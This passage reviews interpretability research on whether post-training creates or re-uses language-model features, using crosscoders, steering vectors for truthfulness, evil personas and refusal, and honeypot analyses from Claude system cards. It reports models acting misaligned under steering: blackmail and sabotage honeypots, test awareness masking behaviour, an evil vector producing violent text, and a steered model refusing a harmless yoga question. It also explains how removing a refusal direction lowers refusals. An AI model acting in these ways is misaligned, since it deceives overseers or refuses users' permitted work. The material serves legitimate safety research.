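The tuned-only features that survive are mostly about the conversation between a user and an assistant. One is active when the user states something false, another when the user asks for a summary, and another when the model lacks the information it needs. A fourth responds to questions about personal feelings and experiences. Its activation was 57 when someone asked Gemma "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Several others respond to different kinds of requests that the model refuses.

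These features also affect the model's output. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the tuned-only part of the description, and ran the tuned model's remaining layers on the result. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting output probabilities were from the tuned model's. Near the start of the answer, adding the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative length closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the old penalty, relative length did not predict which features mattered.

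Adding every feature in the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap between the models near the start of answers, but only 59% over whole answers. There, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the gap as the features did. That error could contain things the base model already had or things tuning added, and a crosscoder can't show what they are.

About 40% of the 134 features are active mainly on the chat template's markers. In another experiment, replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's at those markers alone brought the output about as close to the tuned model's as adding the top half of the features had. The tuned model may collect information about the request at the markers before it answers. If so, a feature for "the user wants a summary" would look new because a base model has no reason to store that information at a marker, even if it can recognise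 a request for a summary elsewhere.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, but the tuned model also uses it on some texts where the base model doesn't. Because the crosscoder has only one score per feature for both models, it needs a separate tuned-only feature to cover those texts, and the corrected training rule encourages this solution. Feature drift would therefore produce a tuned-only feature.

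The old crosscoder contains clear examples of drift. The team found 109 pairs in which a tuned-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. The models seem to represent these concepts the same way but use them in different contexts.

In the corrected crosscoder, no tuned-only feature has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a shared or base-only feature. This is some evidence that tuning adds new directions, but a new direction can still be a mixture of old ones. In the earlier example, the poison direction (0.6, 0.8) is exactly 0.6 of cookery plus 0.8 of chemistry, even though its cosine similarities with them are only 0.6 and 0.8. A model with only the cookery and chemistry directions could learn to combine them, and the combination might appear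 as a new feature in a crosscoder. Whether it counts as a new concept is partly a matter of definition.

The corrected rule could also miss new features. It favors shared features because they help rebuild two activations at once. For example, it favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a tuned-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this preference, which found more false tuned-only features but no more real ones.

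### Dictionaries trained twice on the same model

A simpler way to look for new features is to train one dictionary on the base model and another on the tuned model, then see which features have no match. But two dictionaries trained on the same model don't match well either, as Delisle and Tan's repeated runs showed.

The overlap is even lower with a stricter threshold than their cosine similarity of 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a match only above 0.9. For dictionaries of 16,384 features, each trained on 200 million activations from one layer, only 19.8% of features had a match in a run with a different random starting point. Smaller dictionaries of 2,048 features reached 30.7% with half as much training. The overlap grew with more training, so a low match rate can mean that the dictionaries were undertrained.

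To judge how much tuning changed a model's features, a researcher needs to know how many features would go unmatched between two dictionaries for the base model alone. Suppose 85% of the features in a tuned model's dictionary have no match in the base model's. If 80% would have had no match between two base-model dictionaries, tuning accounts for at most a small part of the difference.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it has only one dictionary. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, avoids it by taking a dictionary trained before fine-tuning and training it further, so each feature can be traced to an earlier one. But features can change even when dictionaries share a starting point. In the experiments with 16,384 features, two dictionaries began from the same random values and saw the same data in a different order, and their overlap still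 fell to 30.0%. A dictionary that has already finished training would probably change less, but researchers should still repeat the further training on the unchanged model before they attribute any change to fine-tuning.

Crosscoder results also vary between runs. On the same layer of the same two models, the 2024 crosscoder classed 1.6% of its features as tuned-only, while Minder and colleagues' version, with the same kind of penalty, classed 4.3% that way. The 2024 dictionary was smaller and its training text lacked Gemma's chat template, which Minder and colleagues suggest as reasons for the gap. A precise count of new features deserves little weight until several crosscoders, trained from different random starting points, agree on it.

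### Snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, compares features between an early snapshot and the final version. The early snapshot could already act as an assistant in Anthropic's tests, so the comparison covers only part of the change from base model to assistant.

Anthropic ran both snapshots on eight sets of evaluation data, averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens, and ranked the features by how much that average had increased. Several of the sets were honeypots, which are scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. In one, the model reads company emails that it could use for blackmail.

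Some of the features that grew most on the honeypots were for fake or artificial content. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" grew most on both a set of synthetic honeypots and a test of whether the model would sabotage research. On the blackmail scenarios, a feature for machine-generated text grew most, followed by one for the rationalist movement and AI safety. The synthetic honeypot result is the most informative because Anthropic measured those activations on the prompts alone, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

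Average activations barely changed on documents like those used in pre-training. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly for features related to formatting, such as the colon after "Human". Even the honeypot rankings include features for word fragments and for punctuation in data files. An automated system wrote most of the feature labels, but people checked and rewrote the labels for the features Anthropic discusses most.

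Some features became less active. On the honeypots, these included one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and another for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign of a real improvement in alignment. It would also be consistent with a model that can still represent such personas but does so less often.

Anthropic then tested whether the growing features affected behaviour. On 100 synthetic honeypots, the final model took no misaligned actions and said in over 80% of cases that it might be in a test. Steering it away from features and directions linked to tests or fiction made such remarks less common. Steering away from some of these also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8% or 9%, while steering with ten random features of the same strength produced none. So at least part of the model's good behaviour on these tests seems to depend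 on features that grew during training. The effect varied with the test, and in a set of financial crime scenarios the rate stayed at zero.

Ranking features by growth can't show whether tuning created a new feature or re-used an old one, whichever snapshot the dictionary was trained on. A dictionary trained on the early snapshot would have no entry for a concept learned later, so the change would show up as growth in the closest old features. A dictionary trained on a later snapshot could have an entry for the new concept, but in the ranking it would look like any other feature that had grown. Telling the two apart would require checking whether each feature was already active on suitable text in the early snapshot.

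Anthropic continued this work in its 2026 system cards. The Claude Opus 4.6 card has a section on white-box model diffing. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, many dictionary features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words, and the Opus 4.6 work used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analyzed how post-training affected "transgressive" actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, that model's dictionary came from a snapshot taken during post-training, so it could include features that the base model lacked.

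For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a lighter check for awareness of being tested, using three directions built from contrasting prompts. The check measures how strongly a concept is present in the finished model, but not whether training strengthened it.

### How far each account holds

Re-use of the base model's features explains most of what researchers have measured. In the corrected crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 62,373 of the 73,728 features were shared, and narrower training on medicine or reasoning added no clear tuned-only features. But a feature counts as "shared" if its directions in the two models have similar lengths, even if they point different ways. In that crosscoder, only 61% of shared features had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and in the rest the directions differed by at least 25 degrees. Some of that difference could be noise from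 training. If it isn't, tuning also changes the directions of existing features, which neither the re-use account nor the new-feature account allows for.

The case for new features is weaker, but about a hundred tuned-only features survive the correction in the larger chat models and affect the model's answers. A base model trained on much of the internet very likely has concepts of a false statement and a request for a summary. It may well lack a feature for "the user has just asked me for a summary", since it has no settled role in a conversation. Most likely, tuning ties existing concepts to the assistant's role and sometimes gives the combination its own direction.

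Researchers could test whether the tuned-only directions are new by searching for them in the base model on text where they are likely to appear, such as interviews, plays and customer service transcripts. If the base model already produces a direction there, tuning did not create it, even if it seems new in chats. Until someone runs this test, an auditor using a dictionary trained on the base model will probably recognise most of an assistant's concepts but may lack entries for those tied to its role, including requests it should refuse.

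## Truthfulness and persona directions that keep working after post-training

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues computed steering directions for behaviours such as sycophancy from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They found that the two sets grew less similar in later layers, apart from a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. Directions from the base model also steered the chat model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15.

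Later work tested this more thoroughly, first for truthfulness and then for character traits such as cruelty and flattery.

### A truthfulness direction from the base model

Du and colleagues computed their truthfulness directions from simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". For Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 12 activations at the last input token to compute separate directions for the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the final tuned model. The three directions had high cosine similarities with one another.

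They then tested whether the base model's direction could read the tuned model's activations. For this they turned it into a probe, which is a simple classifier:

p = σ(h · t)

Here h is the activation, t is the truthfulness direction, σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The team had six sets of statements on different topics. They computed t from five and tested it on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed by learning about one topic.

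For steering, they added t at layers 8 to 12 to make the model call false statements true, and subtracted it to make the model call true statements false. They measured success by how far the model's answer moved towards the opposite one. For false statements, the formula is

intervention effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average probability of answering "TRUE" minus the average probability of answering "FALSE". For true statements, −1 replaces 1 in the denominator. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that the model has become certain of the opposite answer. For example, moving D from −0.8 to 0.82 gives 1.62 / 1.8, or 0.90.

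The results for the final tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Statements tested | Probe accuracy, tuned model's direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Intervention effect, tuned model's direction | Intervention effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
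| Classes of animals | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction worked about as well as the tuned model's own. A vector that only made the model give "TRUE" and "FALSE" equal probability would score at most 0.5, so scores of 0.66 to 0.90 show that the base direction reversed the model's answers.

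In steering, the base model's direction did slightly better than the tuned model's own direction on five of the six sets. On the version with only supervised fine-tuning, and on the tuned version of Mistral-7B, it matched or beat the tuned model's direction on every set, by at most 0.02. This small advantage probably means little, because the steering formula adds each direction at its natural length, and the base model's direction would have a stronger effect if it were longer.

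On the statements about cities, the base direction classified the base model's activations with 81.06% accuracy and the tuned model's with 95.91%. Post-training may have made true and false statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed. But the probe has no adjustable threshold, so a shift in the average activation could also explain the higher accuracy.

These experiments test a narrow kind of truthfulness. The model saw four worked examples and then gave a one-word verdict on a plain statement. Successful transfer shows that the later layers still use the direction to produce that verdict, but it doesn't show that the assistant is honest in conversation. The same team found much weaker forward transfer for refusal, though other evidence conflicts with that result.

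### Persona vectors from the first days of pre-training

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas through the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. They used 17 snapshots, mostly from early in training, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens.

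In the original method, Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed an assistant to be evil and recorded its activations. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character, Alex, in the third person. Alex wants to hurt people in one version and help them in the other. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those above 50 on both. The persona vector v is the average activation over the remaining evil continuations minus the average over the harmless ones.

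To steer, they computed

h′ = h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model they were steering. If μ is 40 and c is 0.5, the added vector has length 20, however long v was originally. Activation lengths change a lot during pre-training, so without this correction the same vector could be a small nudge in one snapshot and an overwhelming push in another. It also means that a vector can't appear to transfer well just because it is long.

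The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pre-training. Text from earlier snapshots was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the directions may have formed sooner. At 21 billion tokens, the team gave the model a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. The unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

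Steering towards evil reached its full effect almost immediately in pre-training, while steering towards humour barely worked even by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, while humour needs skills the base model was still learning.

They then added the vectors from each snapshot to the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, as it answered ordinary questions in its chat format. The vectors still raised the trait scores, and vectors from later snapshots generally had larger effects. A direction found after less than 1% of pre-training could therefore steer the model even after the rest of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

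### Which stage weakens the traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the versions of OLMo-3 between the base model and the finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect, probably because the example answers were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly during DPO. Reinforcement learning then reduced the effects only slightly. The researchers conclude that pre-training creates these traits and post-training mostly weakens them, which matters for judging whether a mitigation has removed a trait or only suppressed it.

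Supervised fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the evil vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is probably because evil vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That could explain the result for the new vector they extracted from the fine-tuned model, but not the increase in the transfer experiment, where all the vectors came from base snapshots. Perhaps the fine-tuned model was better at turning the steering into a clearly evil answer, or the chat format made a difference.

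The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Persona vectors were already present in its first public snapshot, taken after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pre-training). Impolite and sycophantic vectors from early snapshots mostly still worked on the tuned version. But for evil, the trait that matters most for safety, vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the tuned version, although vectors from the end of pre-training still worked.

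Apertus also appeared to resist steering less after post-training than OLMo-3 did. However, the team chose new steering strengths (c) for the tuned models. For Apertus, they raised c from 0.2 to 0.5 for the sycophantic vector and from 0.15 to 0.7 for the impolite one. This stronger steering could explain at least some of the apparent lack of suppression. The comparison for the evil vector in OLMo-3 is more reliable because c changed much less, from 0.5 to 0.55.

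### Why a vector with a cosine of 0.3 can still steer

The earliest usable OLMo-3 vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pre-training. That is still far too high to be a coincidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, positive or negative.

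Two vectors can also have exactly the same effect without being very similar. What matters is how far each one moves the activation in a direction that the later layers respond to. Call that direction g, and let p and q be two other directions, perpendicular to g and to each other, that the later layers ignore. All three have length 1. Then take

early vector = 0.6g + 0.8p

final vector = 0.6g + 0.8q

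The cosine between these vectors is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but both move the activation by 0.6 along g, so they have the same effect on the output. If something like this happened in OLMo-3, later pre-training changed parts of the vector that didn't matter much for steering.

A high cosine between the base and tuned versions of a vector also doesn't guarantee that they have the same effect. The vectors p and 0.9p + 0.44g have a cosine of about 0.9, but only the second, which includes g, has any effect. If post-training changed g, a vector could stop working even if its base and tuned versions had a cosine of 1.

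Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general version of this argument. A small push changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Infinitely many vectors would therefore steer the model in the same way, and testing its behaviour could not show which one it normally uses.

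They also extracted vectors for five traits in two ways from tuned Llama and Qwen models. The cosines between the two versions of each vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both do very little would also have similar effects. In another test, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 made little difference, but that length could be tiny compared with the steering vector's. The mathematical argument is more convincing than these experiments.

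Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence. They extracted evil vectors from the final OLMo-3 base model using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarities between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised the average evil score, initially 1.6, by 10 to 13 points. The kind of evil differed somewhat between vectors. Sadism, for example, was very rare with the dialogue vector. Sadism also became more common in the texts used to extract evil vectors as pre-training progressed. A vector extracted early in pre-training might therefore make the assistant evil in a somewhat different way from one extracted later, and a single evil score would not show the difference.

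Some of the difference between early and final vectors may be noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in a similar direction to their average. If they don't, the average is a poor summary, and with few examples it will also be imprecise. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same underlying direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other will be only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Early OLMo-3 snapshots produced fewer usable continuations, so their vectors were probably noisier. Researchers could measure this noise by extracting two vectors from separate halves of the examples at the same snapshot. Their cosine would show how much disagreement to expect when the model hasn't changed.

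### Steering base models with a tuned model's direction

Directions may not work equally well both ways. In a separate experiment on factual knowledge, Du and colleagues copied activations for factual statements between base and tuned models. Copying from base to tuned almost always had the expected effect on the tuned model's answer, but copying from tuned to base often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new representations that the base model can't use.

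For the assistant's character, though, a direction from the tuned model does have a meaningful effect on the base model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had tuned models play 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and recorded their activations. They then calculated

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation while playing other characters)

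Steering tuned models towards the assistant end of this axis made them less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character. Steering them the other way made them more likely to abandon their assistant identity.

The team then took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. A base model has no default assistant persona, so they gave it openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

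When steered towards the assistant end, both base models more often described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's characters became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona mostly grew out of helpful human characters the base model already knew, and later acquired other associations, such as being an AI. The results support the first part of this conclusion quite well, since a direction that existed only in the tuned model would be unlikely to produce helpful professionals in the base model. In the base model, the direction changes what kind of person seems to be speaking, while in the tuned model it also affects how firmly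 the model stays in one particular character.

They also ran the tuned Gemma model's role-playing answers through the base model. The main differences between the characters' activations were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests that the base model could already distinguish the characters, although it doesn't show that the base model would have played them the same way by itself.

### Analogy vectors in Qwen and Gemma

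How well a direction survives post-training seems to depend on the model family. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (October 2026), Xu extracted a direction for explaining things by analogy from seven pairs of base and tuned models, using one set of prompts that asked for technical explanations and another that asked for analogies. The cosine similarity between the base and tuned vectors was above 0.93 in Qwen 2.5 but below 0.66 in Gemma 2.

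Xu links this to the instruction data that Qwen 2.5's developers, unlike Gemma 2's, included in pre-training. Qwen's base models may therefore have already learned to use the analogy direction when answering questions. Galichin and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Qwen's base dictionaries transferred so well.

But the headline cosines are the highest that Xu found across every possible pairing of a base layer with a tuned layer. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, which gives 4,096 pairings. The picture changes when both vectors come from the same layer:

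| Family | Highest cosine across all layer pairs | Cosine at the same layer | Steered base models' scores | Steered tuned models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.37–0.66 | 0.31–0.55 | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.94–0.97 | 0.17–0.46 | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

At the same layer, Qwen's vectors are generally no more alike than Gemma's. The very high cosines between different layers may have little to do with analogies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found could make up most of both vectors at some pair of layers, in which case the vectors would match almost perfectly whatever else they contained. Removing that direction before comparing them would test this.

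Llama doesn't fully fit the explanation either. Its highest cosine similarity is lower than any of Gemma's, yet its base model responded to steering better than Gemma's did. Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions were highly similar in base and tuned versions of the same Llama model, so the result also depends on the concept, and perhaps on how researchers extract its direction.

The behavioural scores need care as well. Another Qwen model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for its analogy, its fluency and how well it addressed the question, and Xu combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which punishes a single low rating heavily. Gemma's base models scored only about 1.2 for addressing the question. Even with perfect analogies and perfect fluency, their combined score would have been

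3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) ≈ 2.4

They could therefore never have matched the tuned models. Xu also found that steering barely changed the output probabilities of Gemma's 9B base model, with a KL divergence of at most 0.018, compared with 0.094 for the tuned version. This is better evidence that the base model doesn't respond to the direction. But the KL divergence for the tuned Qwen2.5-32B model was only 0.004, which Xu interprets as a sign that the direction is already in use. On that reading, a low value can mean either that a direction does nothing or that it is already in use, so KL divergence does little to distinguish the two.

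Xu steered each model with its own vector, so the study did not test whether adding a base model's analogy vector would steer the tuned model. Gemma's cosines of 0.37 to 0.66 don't rule this out, because OLMo-3 vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the final ones still worked.

A failed attempt to steer a tuned model would not prove that the model had lost the concept. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared extracted steering vectors with vectors trained directly to produce a behaviour, across 18 models and nine behaviours. The trained vectors scored 0.68 on average, and the best extracted ones scored 0.17. For speaking like a pirate, extraction failed entirely, while training had some success. The trained method had the advantage of using a separate vector at every layer, whereas extracted vectors were added at just one, but researchers also tried adding extracted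 vectors at every layer. Extraction can therefore miss behaviours that a model can produce. The near-failure of early evil vectors in Apertus could be another example.

### Random vectors, judges and model size

Adding any large vector might make a model behave strangely, so researchers need to check that the chosen direction matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested random vectors of the same length, and vectors made after randomly swapping the labels on their "evil" and "harmless" examples. Both had almost no effect on the trait scores. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, and for sycophancy the random vectors often lowered the score. Xu found a similar result in the tuned Gemma 2 9B model, where random vectors left the overall score at about 3.22 and the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

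Neither check tested transfer, because the researchers steered the same model that the vectors came from. Random vectors probably wouldn't make a tuned assistant evil, so steering it with the base model's vector for a different trait would be a harder test. The evil and impolite vectors changed in similar ways during OLMo-3's pre-training. If the base model's impolite vector also raised the tuned model's evil score, some of the apparent transfer of evil might be transfer of a more general hostility.

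Judge models introduce another uncertainty. People agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's trait scores 91% of the time, but the comparison used only pairs of answers where the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70, which should be easy to tell apart. When the team used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead, all three kinds of evil vector still worked, but the largest average effect came from the dialogue vector rather than the description vector. The evidence that the vectors work therefore seems solid, but small differences between them are less trustworthy. For analogies, the average ratings of 15 people correlated at 0.66 with those of Xu's judge. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" directly.

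The results on transferring truthfulness and persona directions from base to tuned models all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used models with 27 and 70 billion, but tested transfer from tuned to base. Xu's Gemma models show no clear trend with size. Their highest cosines were 0.57 for the 2B model, 0.37 for the 9B model and 0.66 for the 27B model. The amount of post-training may matter more than size, and the largest commercial models probably receive far more of it than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did. Reasoning models would be good candidates for testing whether transfer fails, because their weights usually change more. Researchers could repeat the persona experiments on the reasoning version of OLMo-3 using the existing vectors.

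## Refusal, where the evidence for transfer conflicts

A truthfulness direction from a base model steers the tuned version about as well as the tuned model's own direction. Refusal is a harder case because developers use post-training specifically to teach assistants to decline dangerous requests. Some researchers have found the tuned model's refusal direction already present in base models, while others have found that a base model's refusal direction barely works in the tuned model. Both findings can be true, partly because the first group transferred directions from tuned models to base models and the second did the reverse.

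### The tuned model's direction in base models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 tuned models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction. They then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

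Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B replied that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models refuse less, so refusal in these models seems to depend on it.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the direction in four base models. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each one and measured the cosine similarity between the last-token activation and the tuned model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the tuned models. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing direction instead of creating a new one.

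But this test only measures activations along the direction. It shows that a base model separates the two kinds of request, not that the direction has anything to do with refusing. The harmful instructions differ from the harmless ones in subject matter, and in a tuned model they also differ in whether the model refuses. Subtracting the averages mixes the two differences, so in a base model the "refusal direction" could mostly represent dangerous topics.

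In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the tuned versions.

They also steered the Qwen and Gemma base models with refusal directions taken from either the base model itself or its tuned version. Both kinds raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made the base models refuse harmless requests too. The wording of the answers differed only slightly between the two. So the later layers of these base models can already turn the tuned model's direction into a refusal, which is much stronger evidence of transfer than the cosine similarities.

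### The base model's direction in tuned models

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer. They extracted refusal directions from base and tuned models and added them while the tuned models answered 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts refused:

| Tuned model | No steering | Tuned model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
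| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama, the base direction also had a very low cosine similarity with both tuned directions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited.

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B are the same models in which Kissane and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer. The findings are compatible because Kissane's team moved directions from the tuned model to the base model, while Du's team moved them from base to tuned. The tuned direction works in the base model, but the base direction seems to lack something needed to work in the tuned model.

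The low cosine similarity adds little to this, because geometrically different directions can increase refusals to a similar extent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found this with directions extracted for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The steering results are the main evidence against forward transfer, but some details of the set-up could have made transfer look weaker than it is.

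One possible reason for the conflict is the strength of the steering. Du and colleagues added each direction at its natural length, whereas Kissane and colleagues multiplied theirs by an adjustable coefficient. A base model that reacts less strongly to harmful requests would produce a shorter and therefore weaker vector. Even in the Llama base model, the base direction caused refusals on only 59% of harmless prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by scaling the base direction to the length of the tuned one and adding it again.

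The Llama directions also came from different token positions, the fourth-last token of the prompt for the base model and the last for the Instruct model, so they may represent different stages of reading a request. This can't fully explain the incomplete transfer, because both Qwen directions came from the same layer, the last token and the same chat template. That makes Qwen the cleanest comparison in the table, and among the final models, it is also where transfer worked best. Compared with no steering, the base direction produced 24 more refusals per 100 prompts and the tuned direction 65 more, so a little over a third of the effect transferred.

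On harmful prompts, adding the base direction to the tuned Qwen model raised refusals from 85% to 100%, the same rate as adding the tuned model's own direction. The base direction can evidently increase refusals when the request already contains grounds for refusal, but it often can't cause refusal alone.

### The odd result for supervised fine-tuning

The 85% in the first row is surprising because the base direction worked better there than in the base model it came from. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model so prone to refuse that a weak push is enough, and that the preference training in Llama Instruct then reduced this tendency.

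That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. The supervised model comes from the separate Tülu 3 project, while Meta produced Llama Instruct with its own data. The two share a base model but aren't consecutive stages of one training run, so differences in their supervised examples could explain the gap equally well. A better test would follow one model through its published stages, as the persona study did with OLMo-3.

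The team also found that adding the Tülu model's refusal direction to Llama Instruct made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts. Different developers post-trained these two models separately from the same base model, so we would have little reason to expect this transfer if post-training created each refusal direction from nothing. The result suggests that both developers' training built on something already in the base model, which the base model's own harmful-minus-harmless difference mostly missed. Similar training examples could also have pushed both models the same way, so the evidence is only suggestive.

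### Rebuilding the refusal direction from a dictionary

If tuning re-uses the base model's features, a dictionary trained on the base model should contain features that can be combined into the tuned model's refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues tested this at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the features of one base-trained dictionary by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once using the tuned model's activations and once using the base model's. They then looked for the non-negative combination of the top features that was closest to the tuned model's refusal direction.

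The square of the cosine gives the share of the direction's squared length that the combination accounts for:

| Features used | Chosen on the tuned model: cosine | Share explained | Chosen on the base model: cosine | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 | 1% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 | 12% |

Only 5 features appeared in both the set of 64 chosen on the base model and the set of 64 chosen on the tuned model. When Galichin and colleagues added the directions rebuilt from these features to the tuned model on harmless prompts, those from the tuned model's set caused refusals about half the time, while those from the base model's set never exceeded 5%. They take this as evidence that refusal comes from feature drift.

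The experiment shows that features that existed before tuning can carry a good part of refusal. But even the better set of features leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and that remainder could include directions created by tuning, which a dictionary trained on the base model can't contain.

The comparison between the two sets also favors the features selected on the tuned model, because the target was the tuned model's direction. The base model also saw the prompts without a chat template, which could account for some of the low overlap. In addition, a best-fitting combination with a cosine of 0.51 is only 0.51 times as long as the original direction, so its push along the refusal direction is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26% of the full push. For the base-chosen features, it is 12%. If refusal only sets in beyond a certain push, the smaller push might explain much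 of the failure. Scaling both combinations to give the same push would show whether it does.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a far better reconstruction of the tuned Gemma 2 2B model's refusal direction. The reconstruction from the base model's Gemma Scope dictionaries had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original direction, which accounts for 74% of its squared length. Training the dictionaries further on real chatbot conversations raised the similarity to 0.98, or 96% of the squared length.

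The gap between 0.51 and 0.86 probably comes mostly from Galichin's team allowing at most 64 features, while Yeo's team set no such limit on the reconstruction. If so, the base dictionary contains most of the refusal direction, but spread across many features, none of which would look like "refusal" to someone browsing the dictionary. The dictionaries also differ, so the two numbers don't measure exactly the same thing.

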